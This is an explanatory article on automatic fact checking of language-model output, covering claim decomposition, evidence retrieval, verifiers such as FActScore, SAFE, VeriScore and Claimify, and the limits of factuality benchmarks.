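# Automatic fact checking of language-model output and the limits of factuality benchmarks

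## What it means to check a model's text against the facts

Automatic fact checking of language-model output means using software to judge whether the statements in machine-written text are true. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Much of what they write is correct, but they also present false or unfounded statements as fact, in the same fluent prose. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. To compare models, researchers use factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or writing tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

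Consider a short biography of the kind a chatbot might produce:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, which she shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and the 1911 Prize in Chemistry. She was an inspiring teacher. She died in Paris in 1934.

The last sentence is wrong, because Curie died in 1934 in a sanatorium at Passy, in the Alpine department of Haute-Savoie. A reader who knows that she made her career in Paris has no reason to question it. MBZUAI's *New resources for fact-checking LLMs presented at EMNLP* (2024), a summary of research at a university in Abu Dhabi, estimated that roughly 10% of popular models' claims were false. It noted that readers struggle to spot these claims because they are mixed with accurate ones and stated just as confidently. Later models have the same problem. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.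 Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for NPR, described a study of seven AI chatbots and search tools before the United States midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could have made a voter miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### From checking by hand to checking single claims

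A journalist who checks a politician's statement about jobs has to find the figures, judge the sources and compare the statement with the evidence. This can take several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021). Few organisations do this work. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, slightly down from six months earlier.

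Some fact-checkers and journalists now check chatbots' answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British charity's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies by hand. They found that most answers were reliable, but some gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answer questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 20% had major accuracy problems. Even studies of this size cover only a small fraction of what chatbots write in a day.

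Researchers began automating fact checking well before ChatGPT appeared. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed dividing it into three tasks: identifying the claims to check, finding evidence, and producing a verdict. Their dataset contained 106 claims, while *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contained 185,445. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, wrote claims that each held a single piece of information, and then altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled every claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For claims they labelled supported or refuted, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label.

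Annotators had to take care to distinguish refuted claims from unsettled ones. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to mark such a claim as lacking enough information.

Thorne and colleagues' own system searched for Wikipedia pages that shared distinctive words with the claim, picked the closest sentences, and passed them to a classifier that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When they also required the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.87%, so more than a third of the system's correct labels came without that evidence. Part of the gap may exist because the annotators missed some valid evidence. They had recorded only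 about 72% of what more thorough colleagues found.

In the same year Graves, in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, concluded that software could verify a narrow range of simple factual claims and that full automation remained "a distant goal". FEVER's claims are of this simple kind. They came ready-made and averaged nine or ten words, and 87% of them need only one Wikipedia page to check, according to a count cited in *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese dataset of the same type. A chatbot's paragraph doesn't come as separate short claims, but language models have since become good enough to split it into them, as FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring biographies, does. If the splitting goes well, it turns one hard problem into many of the simple ones that Graves thought software could handle.

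### Correct, or faithful to a source

A checker can test a claim for factual correctness or faithfulness. A claim is factually correct if it agrees with the way things are, and faithful if it agrees with a supplied document, whether or not the document is true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarize an old encyclopedia entry that wrongly says Marie Curie died in Paris. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful to the entry but factually incorrect. Changing "Paris" to "Passy", where she died, would correct the error but make the summary unfaithful.

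The distinction took shape in research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every part of a one-sentence news summary that the article did not support, and found such parts in more than 70% of summaries. One model's summary of an article about a London mayoral race correctly added the year of the election, 2016, which the article never gave. Maynez and colleagues called a true addition like this a "factual hallucination". Whether "hallucination" meant unsupported or false made little practical difference in their data, because over 90% of the material that summaries added was wrong. Many researchers have since come to use the word for any fluent content that is wrong about the world, a shift that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces.

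The choice makes a large difference when the supplied text is only a few words long. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied questions that come with short reference answers. Write $R$ for the reference and $c$ for a claim in the model's answer. There are then two rules for calling the answer a hallucination:

- Under the faithfulness rule, it is one if $R$ fails to support any claim in it ($R \not\models c$ for some $c$).
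- Under the factual-correctness rule, it is one if $R$ contradicts some claim ($R \models \neg c$), or if some specific claim is untrue.

A model might be asked where Marie Curie was born and answer "Warsaw, in 1867", when the reference answer is only "Warsaw". This is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule because the year is not in the reference, but it is correct under the factuality rule because the year is true.

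Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers by the factual-correctness rule, then had several LLM judges (language models that grade another model's answers) label the same answers under different instructions. Of the 300 answers that came from the small model Mistral-7B, people labelled 51% as hallucinated. The judge GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of these 300 answers when its prompt described faithfulness, and 59% when its prompt described factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 54% with the faithfulness prompt, so the two judges applied different criteria even when given the same wording. Faithfulness is a sound aim when the task is to summarise a contract or a medical record, but it causes problems when a benchmark is meant to measure truth and its judge instead measures overlap with a two-word reference.

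Even a checker that aims at truth works by comparing one text with another. Guo and colleagues observe that most systems assume a source such as Wikipedia is trustworthy and treat agreement with it as truth. They therefore recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false".

### A whole text, or one question

Long-form evaluation checks everything in a text such as the Curie biography. Short-form evaluation grades the reply to a question with a known answer, such as "Where did Marie Curie die?" Short questions take less work to grade and leave less room for dispute, and well-known benchmarks such as SimpleQA consist entirely of them. The questions also fix in advance which facts are tested, whereas the content of a long answer depends largely on the model.

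In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether a model's score on short questions predicts the accuracy of its longer writing. If it did, there would be little need for the more laborious method. They asked 16 models five questions on each of 600 topics, first separately and then in a single request. Almost every model did better on the separate questions. Within the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. For roughly three quarters of the facts, the two replies were either both right or both wrong, but for every model, both were wrong more often than both were right.

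The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and a request containing five questions is not quite an essay, so the percentages probably do not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026. Still, the result shows that a model's answer to a direct question can differ from what it writes in a longer text. For example, it can answer "Passy" when asked directly and write "Paris" in the biography.

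### Four steps from a passage to a score

Most long-form checkers extract claims from a text, gather evidence, reach a verdict on each claim and compute a score, though the details vary. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of this process.

A language model first splits the passage into short claims that each state one piece of information, a step called decomposition. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, which is called decontextualisation. For example, "She died in 1934" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1934". Next, the checker searches a source such as Wikipedia or the web for passages relevant to each claim. A verifier, usually another language model, compares the claim with these passages and judges it supported, contradicted, or not settled by the evidence. With good evidence and a careful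 verifier, the claims in the Curie biography would receive the following verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Supported |
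| Marie Curie was an inspiring teacher. | Not settled (opinion) |
| Marie Curie died in Paris. | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie died in 1934. | Supported |

The claim about Paris differs from the one about Shakira because a person can have two citizenships but can die in only one place. Evidence for Haute-Savoie is therefore evidence against Paris. A verifier could still mistake a snippet with only the words "died in Passy" for support for the false claim, because Passy is also the name of a district of Paris.

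The last step is arithmetic. The usual score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims counted}}$$

Six claims are supported, but the score depends on how a checker treats the opinion about teaching. Guo and colleagues class opinions as uncheckable, and a checker built on that view drops the sentence and reports 6/7, or 86%. Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "not settled" into a single label, "unsupported". If such a checker keeps the opinion, it reports 6/8, or 75%. The two scores differ by 11 percentage points, though the checkers agree on every fact about Marie Curie. A third checker might find a former pupil's praise on the web, count the opinion as supported, and report 7/8.

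Developers also choose whether to count claims or whole answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both for four models in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. Which of the two models does better depends on the measure, though differences this small may be noise. The gap between o3's 12.7% and 22.0% is not noise, and a headline could give either number as its "hallucination rate". The Curie biography has one wrong claim in seven, but counted as a whole answer, it fails if a wrong place of death is a major error.

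These calculations assume that the verdicts are correct, but they may not be. In research that MBZUAI summarised in 2024, some of the best automatic checkers missed nearly 40% of the false claims that language models had made. A checker that misses the false claim about Paris would give the biography 7/7.

Even if every verdict were right, the score would also ignore missing facts. The biography never mentions polonium or radium, the elements that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered, but this does not lower its score. If it were cut down to its opening sentence, it would score 100%. Some measures, such as F1@K, also give credit for the number of supported claims, which penalises very short answers but does not account for which facts are missing.

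## Claims: cutting text into statements that can be checked

The Curie biography scored 86% or 75% depending on whether a checker kept one opinion in its list of claims. Software produces that list, and different programs produce very different lists from the same text. The idea that each claim should state one piece of information goes back to FActScore, and many researchers have since tried to define what counts as one piece when the text is not a simple biography.

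### FActScore and the atomic fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed FActScore to grade long answers that mix true and false statements. Sentences were too coarse a unit for this, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Marking such a sentence wrong ignores its supported pieces, and graders can easily disagree about whether to label it "partly supported".

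Min and colleagues therefore split each text into claims, which they call atomic facts, and compute its factual precision, the share of those facts supported by a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower the score. The score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source contains no contradictions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

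For the human study, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search tool PerplexityAI for a biography of each. InstructGPT first split every biography into facts, and freelance annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then looked up each fact in English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model, and each biography cost about $4 to check.

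InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three did worse on obscure people, and ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the least known. PerplexityAI's score looks low for a tool that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. It is low partly because irrelevant facts count against a model, and PerplexityAI often pasted in search results about something else. Without the irrelevant facts, PerplexityAI would score roughly 85% and ChatGPT about 65%.

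Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the text and judge the facts. They reported an error below 2%, which is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, using the best variant for each model. The variant that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. The gap can also hide wrong verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A variant with ChatGPT as the judge was more accurate on single facts, but its overall score was further from the human score for two of the three models because most of its mistakes were accepting false facts.

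The design is still in use, though the models of 2023 are out of date. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. SAFE, a checker from Google, replaced Wikipedia with web search and added a step that rewrites vague claims. VeriFact is designed to recover facts that a first extraction missed. Other successors changed what counts as a claim.

### How small a claim should be

"California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a program could keep splitting the sentence into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They found no natural stopping point, and did not require claims to be small in their criteria for a good claim.

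How finely a program splits text affects the score. The sentence "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" has the year right and the place wrong, so it scores 1/2 when split into two claims. If the program also extracts "Marie Curie died" and "Paris is a city", the score rises to 3/4. Real checkers do extract trivial claims like these. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. From another text, SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number".

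Some statements cannot be split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be for clear cases of serious misconduct, not political disagreements. Someone could check that Johnson was impeached, but the sentence makes a claim about the precedent.

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three measures of how well a text has been split into claims. Completeness is the probability that the claims taken together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original text. Semantic entropy groups overlapping claims into clusters $C$ and computes $-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$, where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in a cluster. It is zero for a program that returns the text uncut and higher when the claims are numerous and distinct.

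Correctness matters because a language model may fix an error while splitting the text into claims. In Huang's example, a text contains a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty, and the splitter turns it into an accurate claim about his date of birth. The verifier rightly accepts the new claim, so the text gets credit for a claim it doesn't contain.

### Pronouns and missing context

FActScore's splitter leaves pronouns in place. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Flaherty, and a verifier given only this claim has no way to identify whose credits to check. Decontextualisation is the obvious remedy, but adding information to a claim works against splitting, which removes it.

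*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates the conflict with a made-up biography of Quentin Tarantino. It introduces him as an American filmmaker and later says, "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Tarantino was born in 1963. The score for this sentence depends on the order of the steps.

| Order of steps | Resulting claims | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
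| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three claims, each now about Tarantino in the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 3 of 4 |

In the second row, every claim now contains the false decade. In the third, the sentence is credited with a fact the biography already stated elsewhere.

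Wanner and colleagues propose DnDScore, which gives the verifier both the short and long versions of each claim. The verifier judges the short version and uses the long one only to interpret it. They tried several combinations of steps on biographies written by 12 language models. FActScore's verifier gave an average score of 33% when they only split the texts into claims, and 46% when they then added context. DnDScore gave averages between 42% and 62%, depending on how they produced the claims and the context. They did not compare these averages with human verdicts, so it is unclear which is closest to the truth.

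The context a model adds to a claim can be wrong. The claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" failed verification on its own, perhaps because several princes have had that name. It passed after a model added that he is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a claim containing a false clause. In another case, a model added a different wrestler's real name to a true claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The claim then failed, although DnDScore still accepted it.

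Metropolitansky and Larson suggest using the verdict to judge whether a claim has enough context. Suppose a text says that John Smith spoke up for government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and a program extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the claim would fail although the text was right. Their test adds as much context as possible to the claim, searches again, and checks whether the verdict changes or the original evidence fails to support the fuller claim. Roughly one claim in five had such a problem with each of four extraction methods.

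### Opinions and advice

Biographies consist mostly of checkable statements, but answers to everyday questions also contain advice, comparisons and stories. One text in Song and colleagues' study compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. FActScore and SAFE extract such remarks as claims, and this can lower a text's score, as the opinion about Curie's teaching did.

Song and colleagues built VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity it needs to refer to something in the real world. VeriScore therefore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" whole, although FActScore's definition would split it.

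VeriScore gives a language model one marked sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the user's question if there was one. The model lists the verifiable claims in the marked sentence, using the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns and vague references. If the sentence contains only advice, fiction or opinion, the model extracts nothing. With GPT-4 as the extractor, VeriScore found 0.03 claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books.

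Three human raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts of eight kinds. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those were close calls. The comparison favoured VeriScore in two ways. Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's final step, which discards irrelevant claims, to save time and money. They also asked raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. A later test by Metropolitansky and Larson suggests that VeriScore achieves this partly by leaving out a lot.

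### Sentences with more than one reading

A sentence can be checkable but ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson give this example: "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. A program that picks a reading at random may check a claim the writer never meant.

Claimify, their extraction method, takes a question and its answer and handles each sentence in stages:

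1. **Selection.** A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops the sentence if not, and otherwise removes any unverifiable parts.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It then asks whether readers who had seen the question and the surrounding sentences would probably agree on one. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
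3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify rarely gives up on a sentence. Depending on the language model, it discarded at most 5.4% as impossible to disambiguate.

Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers to test Claimify, and found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. Claimify agreed with the human labels on 91.8% of sentences, VeriScore on 79.0% and SAFE on 65.0%. Metropolitansky and Larson then had GPT-4o split sentences into smaller elements and check which elements each method's claims covered. DnD, the fourth method in the table, is the one-step splitter that Wanner and colleagues developed alongside DnDScore.

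| Method | Claims assessed | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

One method produced almost four times as many claims as another from the same set of answers. VeriScore rarely extracts opinions, but it misses 44% of the content a checker could have verified, and errors in that content cannot affect the score.

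GPT-4o was both the extractor and the judge in this comparison, and it judged by criteria that Claimify's own developers had written. When the developers checked samples by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o on 5 of 80 judgements about whether a claim followed from the text, and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in 80 sentences. They also acknowledge that Claimify may accept claims that contain no ambiguous words but lack the context needed to check them. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" may well pass, although nobody can check it without knowing the period.

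### Whether splitting helps the checker

Texts are usually split because verifiers do better on simple claims. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by asking for one verdict on whether a whole text was supported, with and without splitting it first. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

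| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's claims | FActScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting text into claims lowered MiniCheck's score by up to nine points on short statements, which had little to split. The claims FActScore produced raised the score of AlignScore, the weakest verifier, and lowered that of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest.

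Hu and colleagues looked at cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Some claims had lost context or become vague, some repeated each other, and some had changed the text's meaning. FActScore tended to split too finely, while VeriScore tended to omit information. From a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet, FActScore's prompt produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", with no mention of what it was a factor in. VeriScore's prompt dropped the sentence about those factors. When a model reviewed FActScore's splits for such errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

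They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a verifier's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original text and $k_d$ for the simpler claims. Let $e_r$ be the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, and $E$ the combined error from splitting and from many searches. The gain from splitting is then

$$A(k_d)(1-E)-A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Suppose that $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%. If a weak verifier is right on 60% of whole texts and 80% of simple claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 to 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. If a strong verifier is right on 88% of whole texts and 92% of simple claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 0.84 to 0.78. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately.

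They varied both the length of the text and the number of pieces. For single-claim texts, the F1 score of the verdicts fell from 0.94 when the text was left whole to 0.85 when it was cut into nine pieces. For nine-claim texts, the score rose from 0.62 when left whole to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

In the experiment, each text received a single verdict. A checker that reports the share of supported claims, or shows a reader that "Paris" is the mistake, still has to divide the text somehow, even if a strong verifier would be more accurate when judging the text as a whole.

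### Fitting the claims to the verifier

A splitter could adapt to each verifier if verifiers differ in how many facts they can handle at once. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with four facts has size 2. They found that verifiers were most confident at different sizes. With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, and a smaller T5 model about groups of four, although the T5 model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

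Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split a claim in two or leave it alone. After each split, the network receives the change in the verifier's confidence as a reward. The language models that split and check the claims are not changed. Average confidence rose by 0.07, and accuracy on larger claims from PerplexityAI's biographies rose by 0.12. On ChatGPT's biographies there was little or no gain. The network was trained to raise the verifier's confidence, which did not always raise its accuracy. With four-fact claims and retrieved evidence, the verifier was more confident than with FActScore's prompt, but its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for that prompt.

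Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, reward correct verdicts instead. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the splits of a much larger model. The small model then generated several splits for each sentence. Its reward was higher when the verifier's combined verdict was closer to the human label, an LLM judge approved of the claims, and the output had the right format. The verifier, MiniCheck, did not change during training. Across six test settings, the trained splitter reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt, 65.9% for dynamic decomposition and 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. It produced about 8 claims per text, versus 23 for FActScore's prompt.

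When Magomere and colleagues removed the judge's approval from the reward and skipped the imitation stage, leaving only verdicts and format to be rewarded, the model made fewer and larger claims and did worse on ChatGPT's answers than before training. Their comparison lacks a run without splitting. On those same answers, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 56.4% with the fully trained splitter, while Hu and colleagues got 56.8% in a similar set-up with the answers left whole.

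*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with whole sentences and breaks down only the complicated ones. The program lists the people, places, dates and other entities in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects. If the links join all the entities in a compact network, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. If the network is stretched out or splits into separate parts, the verifier judges each link. For any link that remains unsettled, the program writes new claims and searches again.

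Wang and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its accuracy by the share of sentences it covered, and ElementCheck had the best average score with each of five language models. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from less than one point to almost twelve. On sentences that VeriScore also covered, the two were about equally good at distinguishing supported sentences from unsupported ones, but ElementCheck was better at separating contradicted sentences from unsettled ones. The network itself contributes little, since choosing the same number of sentences for closer inspection by length, by number of entities or at random lowered accuracy by less than one point.

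### True parts that make a false whole

Consider this short biography:

> Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn in 1963. He won six NBA championships with the Chicago Bulls. He received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1985, and later taught at Berkeley.

The first two sentences describe the basketball player, and the third describes the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan. Together they make five claims (place of birth, year of birth, championships, doctorate and teaching), each of which is true of a man called Michael Jordan. A checker that looks up every claim separately can find support for all of them and report 5/5, even though no one man fits all five.

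*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) introduces D-FActScore for such cases. D-FActScore groups the claims by paragraph and checks each group against the one person who fits it best. Here that is the basketball player, and the score drops to 3/5. But the result depends on where the paragraphs break. If the chatbot started a new paragraph before mentioning the doctorate, each paragraph could match a different Jordan, and the score would return to 5/5.

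VeriScore and Claimify would probably miss the error. Both replace "he" with "Michael Jordan", which doesn't identify which Michael Jordan is meant. Claimify checks the text for ambiguity, but readers would agree that "he" is the basketball player. DnDScore could catch the error if the added context read "Michael Jordan, the basketball player" and the verifier used that context, which it failed to do with Prince Daniel's supposed brother. ElementCheck would judge the third sentence as a unit, but everything in it is true of the professor.

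The same thing can happen in a sentence about only one person. "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize because she had discovered polonium" splits into two true claims, that she won the prize and that she discovered polonium. But the "because" is false, since the 1903 prize was for research on radiation and the 1911 prize recognised the discovery of polonium and radium. To preserve such links, Magomere and colleagues' splitter has to identify causal and other relations before it writes any claims. A checker that judges the whole sentence also evaluates the "because". Neither method helps much when the cause and effect are in different sentences, and Wang and colleagues concede that ElementCheck only partly deals with such errors.

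## Evidence: what a claim is checked against

Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page about the newspaper lists him among its staff, but his own page didn't mention the job when annotators working for Min and colleagues checked a biography of him. The annotators marked the claim as unsupported, which Min and colleagues later counted as an annotation error. A checker that reads only Arbore's page would make the same mistake, however well it split the biography into claims.

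Since checkers treat agreement with a source as truth, whoever picks the source decides which claims will pass.

| Evidence source | What the checker takes to be true | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One reference article | The article's contents, and often that it leaves out nothing important | Rejecting a true claim that appears only on another page |
| All of Wikipedia | The contents of any page | Failing to find the right page |
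| Live web search | The contents of the top results | Accepting a popular error |
| A supplied document | The document's contents | Repeating the document's errors |
| The checker's own memory | Whatever the model learned in training | Accepting a false belief that the checked model shares |

A larger source contains more answers but makes them harder to find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model check the same 293 claims twice. The first time, it searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used. The second time, it searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages or a full archive of web pages, depending on the dataset. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model run extra searches did not restore it.

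A supplied document removes the need to search, but the judge might not base its verdict on that document alone. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) cites research in which judges made errors because the reference conflicted with their prior knowledge.

### SAFE: checking against web search

SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) by Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It uses a language model for every step except the search itself. Applied to the false sentence in the Curie biography, it would work roughly like this:

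1. **Split.** The model splits "She died in Paris in 1934" into "She died in Paris" and "She died in 1934".
2. **Make self-contained.** It rewrites the first fact as "Marie Curie died in Paris".
3. **Test relevance.** It decides whether the fact helps to answer the user's question, and drops it if not.
4. **Search.** It writes a Google query, such as "Marie Curie place of death", reads the results and uses them to write the next query. By default it does this five times for each fact.
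5. **Judge.** It reasons about all the results together and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

Checking facts by search, as SAFE does, takes a lot of computation. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for an answer with $N$ sentences and $M$ facts, SAFE makes $N + (3+q)M$ calls to the language model and $qM$ searches, where $q$ is the number of searches per fact. In one example, SAFE extracted 57 facts from an answer of 19 sentences. At five searches per fact, that comes to 475 calls and 285 searches.

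### Whether SAFE is better than people

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with existing human labels for 16,011 facts. According to The Decoder, the two agreed on 72% of them. The developers then re-examined 100 of the disagreements. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human annotators were right in 19, and both were wrong in 5. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer and the annotators $4. The paper concluded that such systems can be "superhuman" at this task. Its argument has the following steps:

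1. SAFE and the annotators disagreed on 28% of the facts.
2. In a sample of those disagreements, SAFE was right four times as often.
3. The sample was typical, and the people who re-examined it judged correctly.
4. SAFE was therefore more accurate than these annotators.
5. These annotators show how well people can do the task.
6. SAFE is therefore better than people.

If the third premise holds, the fourth follows, and the lead is $0.28 \times (0.76 - 0.19)$, or about 16 percentage points, regardless of how often both were wrong when they agreed.

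The fifth premise is the weak one. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The labels came from the FActScore study, whose annotators were freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour and were not professional fact-checkers.

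The annotators also had less evidence, since they could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE and the developers who settled the disagreements could search the web. An annotator who correctly found no support in Wikipedia would be counted as wrong if another website confirmed the fact. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore come from better access to evidence, which would weaken even the fourth step as a claim about skill.

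One possible reply to Marcus is that experts make many mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right. About four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have accepted many false claims. When they later reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds.

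This weakens the assumption that experts set a high standard, but it doesn't show that SAFE meets that standard. SAFE was right on 55.9% of the wider set of claims from these reports, even with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The task was also unusually hard, since checking a single claim could take hours.

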